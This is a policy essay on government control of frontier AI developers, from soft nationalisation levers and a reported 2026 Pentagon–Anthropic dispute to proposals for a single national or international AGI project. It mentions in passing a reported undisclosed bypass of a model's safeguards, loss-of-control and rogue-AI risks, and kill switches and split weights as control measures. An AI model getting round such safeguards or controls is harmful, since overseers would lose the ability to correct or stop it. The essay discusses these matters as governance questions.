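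Requiring approval before release would close that gap, but it needs an act of Congress. An analysis in Just Security, a legal journal, argued that courts would quickly stop a permit system that had no statute behind it. Even if Congress passed one, American courts are wary of prior restraint, an official ban on speech before it is published, and it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing law include First Amendment protections whether or not they do. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

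Export controls can apply even inside the United States, because American law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export, and frontier developers have foreign customers and staff. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a model's weights are public, the controls work only at the right chokepoints.

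The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill government orders first and decide who gets scarce materials. These powers could secure chips or computing time for a defence project, but they are poorly suited to a dispute about what a model should refuse to do. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms. A developer could argue that it has never sold a version of its model without safeguards, and the government could reply that it wants the same product with fewer restrictions. It is unclear which argument a court would accept.

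Government equity stakes have become common outside AI. Sandler, in *State Capitalism in America*, lists a 10% holding in the chipmaker Intel, $400 million for the rare-earths company MP Materials, and a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives its owner a veto over certain decisions. Sandler argues that most of these deals lack a sound basis in federal spending law. MP Materials warned investors that a court or Congress might find its deal unauthorised or void. Even so, a small stake can give a government more influence than its votes alone would. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the administration used its golden share to stop US Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials have also held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or a part of their profits.

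Research is the hardest thing for a government to direct from outside. It can choose which topics to fund and classify the results, but secrecy orders over privately funded work would again raise the problem of prior restraint. Congress gave the government the power to impose secrecy on private nuclear weapons research in 1946, but has not done so for AI.

### Cheng and Katzke on control and ownership

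In 2024, AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke coined the term "soft nationalisation" for the combined use of these levers on AI. They were forecasting what the American government might do and did not recommend the policy.

Cheng and Katzke expected the government to have fairly specific aims: keeping advanced AI away from rivals, using it for defence and intelligence, and preventing catastrophic misuse. They argued that officials could pursue each of these without owning a company, and had little reason to want to run the rest of its business. Ownership would also be expensive. Private investors had put more than $1 trillion into the industry, large companies such as Google had built AI into everything else they sold, and Nvidia alone was worth about $3 trillion at the time. American policymakers also tend to believe that competition produced the country's lead and that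 a takeover would endanger it. Cheng and Katzke therefore expected officials to add levers one by one over perhaps two to five years, and to resort to outright nationalisation only if the levers failed.

They illustrated this with three invented crises. When foreign governments lure away researchers in 2027, the US government restricts travel and places liaison officers in the laboratories. When China gains an advantage in autonomous weapons in 2029, the US government demands security clearances and seats on company boards. It buys a company outright only in 2035, when a biotech start-up's AI makes it easy to design extraordinarily lethal viruses. A start-up is much easier to buy than a company like Google.

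One critic replied that the obstacles look large only if the government treats AI as a normal industry. A government that believed superintelligence would decide the country's future could find the money and pass the laws. Cheng and Katzke accepted that this was possible, but thought politicians would take years to become that worried and would try policy levers in the meantime. Another reader objected to calling developers under such controls partly nationalised, since most industries have inspectors and reporting duties and aren't described that way. That seems right, and the label is best kept for cases where officials can determine what a developer builds, releases or sells.

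Later assessments mostly agree with the forecast. The Cairo Review predicts that American control will grow in three stages. The first is visibility, through reporting and tests. The second is conditional permission, where officials decide who may use a model. The third is integration, where developers do classified work and depend on the state for chips and power. According to Claw Times's summary of an investigation by The Atlantic, full seizure is "in all likelihood not going to happen". The events of 2026 are a better test of the forecast than either assessment, because the government used several of the levers within a few months.

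### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

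Neither side gave way. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get the technology on its own terms. Instead, in March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a national security risk to the military's supply chain under two separate laws. Trump banned the company's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it. The earlier threat implied that the military needed Anthropic's technology, which is hard to reconcile with excluding the company as untrustworthy.

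Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which is not how one would treat a suspected saboteur. Her ruling also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

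A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. This designation covers the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

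Together, the rulings set fairly clear limits on procurement, at least until further appeals. The government may refuse to buy a product and keep it out of the work it pays for, but it may not tell the rest of the economy to avoid the seller. It can still do a seller a lot of damage within those limits. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

The case fits the first half of Cheng and Katzke's argument better than the second. The government used levers instead of taking ownership, but it did not get what it had asked for, which was Claude without the two exceptions. An owner could have ordered the change. Control from outside may be a poor substitute for ownership when the disagreement is about what a model should refuse to do.

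Having several developers protects against a careless one, but it also makes it easier for a customer to get around a careful one. The government needed Anthropic less because it had other suppliers. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

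### Pre-release access and the June export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted it to selected partners. The model alarmed the Trump administration, which had promised to leave the industry alone. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours before. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns.

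The weaker version that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on cooperation. The National Security Agency secretly tests models' hacking abilities and decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom officials help choose. A clearing house coordinates repairs to software flaws. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

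In principle, this is close to what supporters of cooperative development want, since it gives defenders an early look at a dangerous capability. But 30 days is a modest share of a lead that various measures put at three to ten months. The Congressional Research Service also notes that a developer can decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the danger. Collecting sensitive details of every frontier model in federal systems also creates an attractive target for spies. The tests cover only cyber abilities. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued within days that they should be mandatory and extend to biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

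The voluntary approach ended after ten days, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models altogether, so Americans lost access too. A company that cannot check every user's nationality has few other ways to comply.

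According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards but gave no specifics. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud division, which hosts the model, had alerted officials. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions. Much of the evidence is classified or disputed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government overreacted. The models became available again on 1 July, after nineteen days.

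At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" but was the best route to a wider release. The administration approved the wider release on 8 July. By early August officials had reportedly finished the voluntary framework the June order called for, but they declined to publish it.

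### Is it licensing?

The administration can point out that its own order explicitly disclaims licensing. No statute requires a developer to get permission, and OpenAI agreed to the request about GPT-5.6. The Cairo Review at first describes the arrangement as "state access without formal state control", which accurately describes the June order.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework voluntary in name only, because every developer has now seen what the Commerce Department can do. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion on the day OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6. It added a more important complaint, that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer has to do to get approval.

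The critics have the stronger argument. If the government can keep a finished model off the market until it is satisfied, a developer needs its permission, whatever the order says. But an ordinary licensing system also has published requirements, an application procedure and a way to appeal. In the summer of 2026, developers faced much of the power of such a system with few of these protections. The government relied on export law, which Congress did not write as a general power over software releases. A determined company might have challenged this in court, but OpenAI would have had to delay a valuable product to find out whether a challenge would succeed.

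There were as many frontier developers after these events as before, but the state had much more control over them. It is harder to tell whether the government wanted safety or dominance, because it cited both in its order and a temporary ban on foreign users serves either purpose.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation that would put powers like these into law. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept independent evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block a training run it judged too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei does not want a general pause.

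The waiting period is the most unusual part. Every measure the government used that summer took effect when a company released or sold a model. A model that stays inside the company and writes its successor's training code may never be released or sold, although a rapid takeoff would begin with this kind of internal use. A compulsory wait would give evaluators time to examine a model before the company used it to build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), who writes a technology newsletter, Anthropic already voluntarily waits 14 days. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposes for the law, presumably because a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors.

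Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", and Zuckerberg and Huang had made much the same complaint about stricter regulation. The complaint has some merit for the audits and assessments, because their fixed costs are trivial for Anthropic but could be painful for a start-up. It is weaker for the waiting period, which would mostly slow the leading companies and give the others time to catch up. A law could limit the damage by applying only to the most capable models, but someone would have to set the threshold, and the companies just above it would lobby to raise it.

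Some people who favor regulation are also suspicious of Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to an earlier essay in which Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous and wants rules, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the company currently winning. Unlike Sacks, who would drop the rules, Karpf wants someone else to write them. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's call for regulation got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a law of this kind, though not necessarily this one.

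### Where the middle route goes wrong

The most obvious danger is that officials will use this power arbitrarily. When they can delay a product without citing a rule, a company has a strong reason to stay on good terms with them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries that a government able to hold up a developer's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety, including concessions about what a model may output. Lin's ruling is the best evidence that this concern is more than theoretical, although the appeals court disagreed about the parallel designation. Arbitrary use can also arise without malice. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, blamed a lack of preparation. In remarks reported by PYMNTS, Khan said that officials who had dismissed the risks had hired nobody to assess them, and so ended up with an "almost vibes-based system".

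Secrecy makes arbitrary decisions harder to detect. The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the unpublished framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Months after officials completed it, the public did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with allied governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a test that measures how well a model attacks power stations would help attackers. But that is not a reason to keep the deadlines, the procedure and the grounds for refusal secret as well.

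The same powers could allow favouritism. Conner imagines officials quietly making one political party's committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the other, or a president holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested. Government shareholdings would add a financial motive. Sandler warns that a company with the state as an investor has a strong incentive to stifle domestic competition, and that a few officials who can raise a share price overnight will be tempted to profit from it. If a government favoured one developer for long enough, the others might drop out, leaving the country with a single project even though no one had proposed it.

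The government can also become dependent on the companies it is trying to control. According to reports in early June, the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. At the time, the Pentagon was fighting in court to keep Anthropic classified as a risk. An agency that relies on a model for intelligence will be slow to recommend withdrawing it, even if the model does badly in a safety test. Officials also depend on the companies for information. In the Fable 5 case, the warning reportedly came from Amazon, which builds its own models and is a major investor in Anthropic, so it is hard to tell whether Amazon stood to gain or lose from the warning. The remedy is for the government to employ enough experts to check what companies tell it. Because there are about five frontier laboratories to watch, the Institute for Security and Technology thinks government-run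 assessments could be faster than setting up a new private industry of assessors.

### The case against state control, and the reply

Thierer would reject the whole approach. In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, he treats equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships as a soft form of nationalisation. He thinks they share the central mistake of the hard form, which is assuming that AI is too important to leave to competition. He argues that nobody knows in advance which designs will work, so a market in which many companies try things will produce more discoveries than a committee that approves them. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago and might never have got past a licensing board. Thierer also argues that political control would make the United States lose its lead over China, which in his view came from private initiative, and would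 let officials influence what AI systems tell the public.

Much of Thierer's evidence concerns regulatory capture. In the 1970s the economist Alfred Kahn ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares. He concluded that it served the airlines so faithfully that the only remedy was to abolish it, and Congress did so. Thierer finds the same pattern in a century of broadcasting and telephone regulation. He quotes Sacks, who warned that nationalising AI would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" already under way.

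The airline case supports Thierer's argument less than it appears to. Deregulation freed fares and routes but left the Federal Aviation Administration in charge of aircraft safety, and few people wanted to change that. Limits on fares and entry protected established airlines from cheaper competitors. Safety rules can do that too, but they also protect passengers and people on the ground. Like those people on the ground, most potential victims of an engineered virus would not be customers of the company whose model helped design it, so competition for customers does little to protect them. Thierer does allow for generally applicable regulation, so he and a moderate supporter of testing may disagree less than his language suggests.

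A second reply is that refusing to write rules does not keep the state out if governments will step in whenever they are alarmed enough, and it leaves developers guessing. The administration came to office opposed to AI regulation, but when a model frightened it in the summer of 2026, it intervened company by company, in what Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a "shadow AI policy". Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, therefore thinks that the June order had the right structure but should have been mandatory. Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily if it discloses the decision, courts can review it and Congress can overturn it.

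Thierer could answer that written rules would not have restrained this administration either, and that a licensing office, once it exists, will look for things to license. He also has a point about China, since RANE, a risk-intelligence firm, judged that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. The Cairo Review adds that open-weight models become more attractive to customers each time Washington shows that it can switch off a closed one. A clear statute would reduce foreign buyers' worry about losing access, since they could see when a withdrawal was likely, but they would still be relying on a product that another country's government could take away.

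## What would a single project be, and what would it take to create one?

Contracts, export controls and release rules steer AI companies that keep competing, but a single project would end that competition at the frontier. No government is known to have created one, so the case for it relies on forecasts and one much-cited precedent, the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

### The case for one project

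Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of the idea in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, a series of essays he published after OpenAI dismissed him. The essay assumes an intelligence explosion in which a decade of AI progress happens in about a year. Regulators need years to test models and agree on standards, but during an explosion somebody might have to decide almost immediately whether to delay the next training run by three months because the safety tests look ambiguous, while spies report that China has stolen the current model. Aschenbrenner thinks only a government has a chain of command fit for such decisions. He compares letting a company's chief executive control superintelligence to giving that person control of the nuclear arsenal.

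The argument from theft has the best evidence behind it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, that keeping model weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help. Aschenbrenner would therefore vet the researchers, monitor them, make them work in secure rooms and have the government protect the data centres. But the RAND finding supports government help with security, which three separate companies could also receive. A merger would leave fewer buildings and people to protect, but it would also put every secret within reach of a single well-placed spy.

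Aschenbrenner's project would also use its lead to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. It would subvert the efforts of states such as North Korea and Iran, shut down rogue AI systems, and offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

Supporters add that a rival will race regardless of what the United States does. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) points to Chinese infrastructure plans worth about $250 billion, adjusted for purchasing power, and concludes that "the race to superintelligence is already on". One would expect such spending from a country racing for superintelligence, but also from one that only wants a lot of ordinary AI.

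Governments have misjudged their rivals before. The Americans who built the atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three to four years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). China is clearly a closer competitor in AI than Germany was in nuclear weapons, as anyone can confirm by downloading and testing its models. But these tests don't reveal what the Chinese government intends to do.

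### Three American proposals and what became of them

Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading developers would "voluntarily" merge by 2027 or 2028 (his quotation marks). Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He suggested a joint venture between the developers, the cloud computing companies and the government, which would work with the companies as the Pentagon works with Boeing. The state would not necessarily own anything. Once the danger had passed, companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did with the 707 airliner after building bombers.

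Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls this the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history, and notes that it is an odd proposal given Aschenbrenner's professed faith in the private sector. It might not strictly be nationalisation, since the shareholders could keep their shares, though they would control very little. The Boeing comparison also supports Aschenbrenner's critics. American aircraft makers kept military secrets while competing with one another and selling to civilians, and one critic argues that AI companies could do the same if AI becomes part of thousands of products.

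Aschenbrenner's forecast looks half right so far. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and national security officials did intervene forcefully in 2026, but without merging any developers. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, concluded from the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models that the government needs intermediate options. Aschenbrenner had also predicted that American developers would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period is over, and Chinese models are only months behind, which is consistent with leaks but also with Chinese researchers being skilled enough to make the advances themselves.

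Samuel Hammond's proposal came a year earlier and had a different purpose. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Hammond recommended a joint venture between the leading companies and the government, with officials from a civilian agency such as the Department of Energy in charge. It would sort AI research by risk:

- Low-risk work, including nearly all commercial products, would continue as before.
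- For somewhat more powerful models, developers would disclose their plans in confidence, accept outside audits and keep the weights private.
- The riskiest training runs could take place only in government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks.

In those data centres, the government would deliberately build models too expensive for any company to justify, including some it had reason to think dangerous. Officials would learn what AI could do years before those capabilities became cheap. Hammond accepts that this might accidentally produce a superintelligence, and would rather that happened under controlled conditions. If alignment turned out to be hopeless, the project would at least supply hard evidence for shutting AI development down, provided the people running it survived the experiment and believed the result.

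The government now tests companies' models but has not made them do their riskiest training in government buildings. Hammond now seems to expect something looser. *What AI nationalization could really look like* quotes a Hammond, apparently the same one, who considers soft nationalisation, rather than taking control of a company, "the much more likely pathway".

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress on China, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its top recommendation, one of 32 according to the technology news site MeriTalk, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Commission defined as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. The programme would have long-term contracts and a "DX rating", a military priority that puts a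 programme's orders ahead of nearly everyone else's. One journalist called the evidence for a race to AGI threadbare. The Commission did not ask for AI developers to merge, and the government could have run the programme with several competing contractors.

A year later, Congress had created no such programme, and the Commission had turned to other priorities. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft (The Tribune, *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*). It also proposed a large initiative on quantum technology (Breaking Defense, *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025).

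On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which combines the national laboratories' data and computers with the work of technology companies. According to China-US Focus, it seeks breakthroughs in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and the government compared it to the Manhattan Project. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* objects that the Manhattan Project built a bomb the government owned, in a war Congress had declared, while Genesis is building a platform with private partners on commercial terms still to be settled. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post says more bluntly that the American state has gone from owner to tenant. Genesis gives scientists better tools but does not limit who may train frontier models, so it is not a single project in any useful sense.

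### Owners, members and aims

Some people want public ownership for reasons that have little to do with China. Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls for seizing the AI companies because their owners threaten people's jobs and freedom. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Either plan could leave several laboratories in place, and neither requires the state to seek a decisive lead.

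A merger of the main firms could leave the state out. The new company would answer to its shareholders and any regulator. It would be a single project only if the law or its own strength kept competitors away.

In Demis Hassabis's idea for an AI counterpart to CERN, several governments would run the project. CERN's member states jointly pay for machines that none of them would build alone, publish the results and do no military work. This arrangement suits particle physics, which has few trade secrets and no customers. An AI laboratory, however, would have to protect its model weights from theft and persuade companies to hand over their most valuable product. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, thinks the main obstacle to a "CERN for AI" is that nobody has written a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries.

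*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which a consortium would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on all other such work and share the benefits. Others could still develop narrower AI models.

| Arrangement | Owner | Members | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
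| Aschenbrenner's national project | A joint venture of companies and the government | The United States, with close allies | A decisive lead |
| Hammond's safety project | The state owns the secure data centres, and companies stay private | Leading American developers | Early knowledge of dangerous capabilities |
| A merger of the main firms | Shareholders | The firms | An end to the race between them, or profit |
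| A laboratory modelled on CERN | Member states | Many countries | Shared research |
| MAGIC | Signatory states | As many countries as will sign | Keeping advanced AI in one secure place |
| MacAskill's international project | Member states and investors | Nine founders, then others | A monopoly long enough to go slowly |

### MacAskill's international project

The philosopher Will MacAskill has worked out an international design in much more detail, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He based it on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. Nine countries would found the project. Five of these, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan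 is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

Each country's votes would be proportional to its shares. The United States would hold 52%, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to any countries that followed the rules. Later members and private investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but private investors would not get votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or setting limits on the values developers train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

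The second condition could be the only real restraint on the United States at the start. If only the founders' shares carried votes then, the United States would have 52 of 67, or 78%, which is more than two thirds, but it would still need to win over five other founders. MacAskill's draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes, so the United States might be able to decide everything by itself until other countries had bought in.

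Members would create the monopoly by banning training runs of more than 10^27 calculations outside the project, unless the project approved the run and could verify that the resulting model would not meaningfully automate AI research. Countries that respected the ban without joining would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude all other countries from any trade in AI.

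The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights, so that no single country could take them.

This is a strategic-advantage project by the usual definition, belonging to an alliance, since MacAskill wants it to be "decisively ahead" of any competitor. The lead is meant to give its members room to pause during an intelligence explosion. He tentatively prefers it to a purely American project and to regulated private companies, though he worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* describes the design as mainly a safer alternative to an American project, not necessarily the ideal. MacAskill admits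 that the threats other countries might use to get a seat, such as withholding chip-making machines, are far-fetched today, but he thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close.

### Chips, weights and people

A government that wanted to create any of these would have to gather chips, data centres, data, model weights, money and staff. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former employee of a frontier developer writing as jhallard, examines what a state can seize. Hardware is relatively easy. New chips take months or years to arrive, but a capable developer could take over an existing data centre in weeks.

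Model weights are easy to copy, but Schneier on Security points out that frontier models lose their value within months, when a newer one appears. A government that seized only the weights would soon need to train new models, and much of the know-how for that exists only in people's heads. According to jhallard, there is no reliable recipe for a frontier model. Researchers rely on instinct about which settings to try and which strange results to believe, and training methods designed for one type of model may not work on another.

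Those researchers can leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, and many of the most valuable staff are already rich. Some chose their employer because of its views on safety. Even if a government used its power to replace a chief executive, it could not force researchers to work 80-hour weeks.

jhallard describes a hypothetical scenario in which the government compels Anthropic to make a version of Claude that no longer refuses military tasks. A few senior alignment researchers resign and the rest work a little less hard. Investors notice the political risk, and the company struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats and classified work. Both slow the company down further, and officials end up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

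This is a plausible account of one company under attack while its competitors are hiring. It fits a full merger less well, because an unhappy researcher would have no other American frontier developer to join. It also matters whether researchers consent. Many physicists worked on the atomic bomb willingly because they feared Hitler, and AI researchers who were frightened enough of China, or of their own models, might do the same. If they thought the government was the main danger, a security clearance system would not make them productive.

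Their bargaining power may also be temporary, because developers are trying to automate AI research. jhallard contrasts a laboratory that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers with one run by 15 executives and many AI systems. Governments have long experience of pressuring executives. This would favour a state that waited, but people with short timelines think there is no time to wait.

The companies themselves have less freedom to move abroad. According to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, the executive branch could use export controls to keep their chips in the country and other laws to block the financial transactions a move would require.

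### Compensation, contracts and antitrust

If the owners refuse to cooperate, the state can take their property for public use, but the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires it to compensate them. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* describes this power, known as eminent domain, as the most direct legal route to nationalisation. A president would probably need a new law to use it on this scale. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

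Companies can claim compensation if a government takes their trade secrets, because the Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. According to Lawfare, Elon Musk's company xAI has already claimed that a California law requiring developers to describe their training data took its secrets without compensation. A government that took a developer's weights, code and data would face the same kind of claim for a far larger sum.

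Courts usually set compensation at market value. In early 2026, jhallard put the leading developers' valuations at around 25 times their revenue. At that multiple, a hypothetical company with $40 billion in annual revenue would cost $1 trillion, or about forty times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's prices. Google DeepMind would be harder to price because the government would have to separate it from a much larger company.

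Threatening a company lowers its share price, but that might not reduce what the government has to pay for it. Courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the government's own project, and the owners would argue that the project began with the first threat. Ackerman suggests giving the owners "$20 and bus fare", which the Fifth Amendment rules out. Schneier on Security's plan would be cheaper and lawful, but the companies would become cheap only if investors thought their technology was worth little, and a race for that technology would then be hard to justify.

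A voluntary merger would not require compensation, but it would run into antitrust law, which forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition. Merging the three frontier developers would do that. The Defense Production Act gives companies some protection from antitrust suits when they work together under government-approved agreements. This protection might cover a joint safety programme, but probably not a permanent merger, which would need an exemption from Congress.

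Existing contracts would cause trouble in either case. Developers owe billions of dollars for computing power they have agreed to buy, and they have customers who depend on their models every day. If the project used every available chip for one training run, somebody would have to compensate those customers or pass a law cancelling their rights. Congress could do all of this in an emergency, but it seems much less likely to act beforehand, when there would still be time to do it well.

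### Would pooling speed the work up?

Aschenbrenner wants to use every chip the allies can find, and MacAskill would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. If the computing power used in the largest runs quadruples every year, tripling it at once would put the project about 9.5 months ahead of that trend, and multiplying it by ten would put it about 20 months ahead. The project would gain this lead only once, and afterwards it could grow only as fast as its budget and its supply of chips and electricity.

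A government could help by promising to buy chips years in advance, commissioning power stations and waiving planning rules, though it could do the same for separate companies. A merger would also end duplicated work, since competing developers hide their best methods from one another and spend heavily on training similar models.

Bureaucracy could erase these gains. If the merged project advanced at 80% of the pace the separate companies would have kept, a 9.5-month head start would last about four years; at half the pace, it would last 19 months. Nobody knows which pace is more realistic. Classified work requires security clearances, which exclude some foreign researchers, and it stops colleagues from talking freely. jhallard expects a developer under close government control to move "at the speed of Lockheed Martin".

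The loss of variety is harder to measure. OpenAI bet early on models that reason step by step, and developers have made different choices about how to design their networks. A single management might have picked one approach and been wrong. The Manhattan Project guarded against this by deliberately pursuing both uranium and plutonium, and several ways of enriching uranium. An AI project could also run rival teams, but it would have to divide its chips among them and lose some of the benefit of pooling them.

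Setting up the project would also take time. Aschenbrenner recounts that Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to warn him that an atomic bomb might be possible, but Enrico Fermi then waited months for a $6,000 grant, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. A similar delay would cancel even the 20-month gain. Pooling is therefore most likely to help if computing power is the bottleneck and the government has prepared well in advance. MacAskill accepts that his project would bring AGI forward and would gladly trade that for the ability to stop and start development, but this would be a bad trade if the leaders never used that ability.

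### The Manhattan Project as a model

Hammond puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money. Lawfare reports that the project took about 0.4% of national income a year, a share equivalent to $100 billion now. The second figure is larger mainly because the American economy has grown so much. MacAskill expects the largest single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so an AI project could cost far more than the Manhattan Project on either measure.

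The government paid for nearly all of the Manhattan Project and owned the result, though companies such as DuPont did much of the work. Poneman (2024) points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are all private. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) considers this difference in political economy decisive and cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. A government that took over or halted the AI companies would have to worry about causing a crash.

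The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of them building and running factories. The Army built secret towns for them, guarded the sites and hunted for spies, as CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes. An AI project's core team might be only a few hundred people, which would make it easier to house and watch, but its chips would come from factories overseas.

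The Manhattan Project was so secret that Congress and the vice president knew almost nothing about it, a precedent that Aschenbrenner would rather not repeat. Soviet spies nevertheless obtained the design of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union did not test one until 1949, because it first had to build reactors and factories. A thief with model weights would face no such delay, so an AI project would need much better security than the Manhattan Project had.

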